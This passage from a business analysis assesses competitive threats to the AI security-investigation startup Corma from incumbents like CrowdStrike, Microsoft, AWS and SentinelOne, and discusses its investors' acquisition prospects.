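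Sceptics can draw the opposite conclusion from the same result. CrowdStrike started from an open NVIDIA model, so it didn't need to pretrain its own. It also trains its models on data from its own sensors and on 15 years of incident response work, which a company founded in 2025 can't match. Microsoft also has a specialised model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, according to Aragon Research's *CrowdStrike Unveils SafeMind for Agentic Cyber*, though it uses the model mostly for code.

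Established companies can also include AI investigation in products that customers already buy. Microsoft planned to add Freitas and Gharib's agent to its E5 business subscription from July, according to Security Point Break (2026). Amazon's cloud division introduced an investigation agent at no extra charge during a public preview, limited to 10 investigations per account per day, according to Help Net Security's *AWS wants GuardDuty to automate the first steps of threat investigations* (2026). SentinelOne combines Claude, GPT and its own models in its existing security platform, according to Techzine's *SentinelOne launches Purple AI Agentic Investigation for customers*. Customers of these companies might accept a slightly worse agent to avoid another contract.

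These companies are probably a bigger threat to Corma than the labs. Corma's agents work inside security tools that customers buy from others, and a supplier that also sells its own agent could restrict access to the logs or charge more for it. The labs have less control over that data, but they still put indirect pressure on Corma because better or cheaper general models improve the products of every company that builds on them.

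Corma's investors could make money even if the company doesn't outlast the labs, because a larger security company might buy it for its staff, simulated networks or model. But the new investors bought in at a $1 billion valuation, so the sale price would have to be well above that to give them the return they probably expect. A buyer would also want to know whether it could get the same results by training an open model on its own customers' data, as CrowdStrike did.
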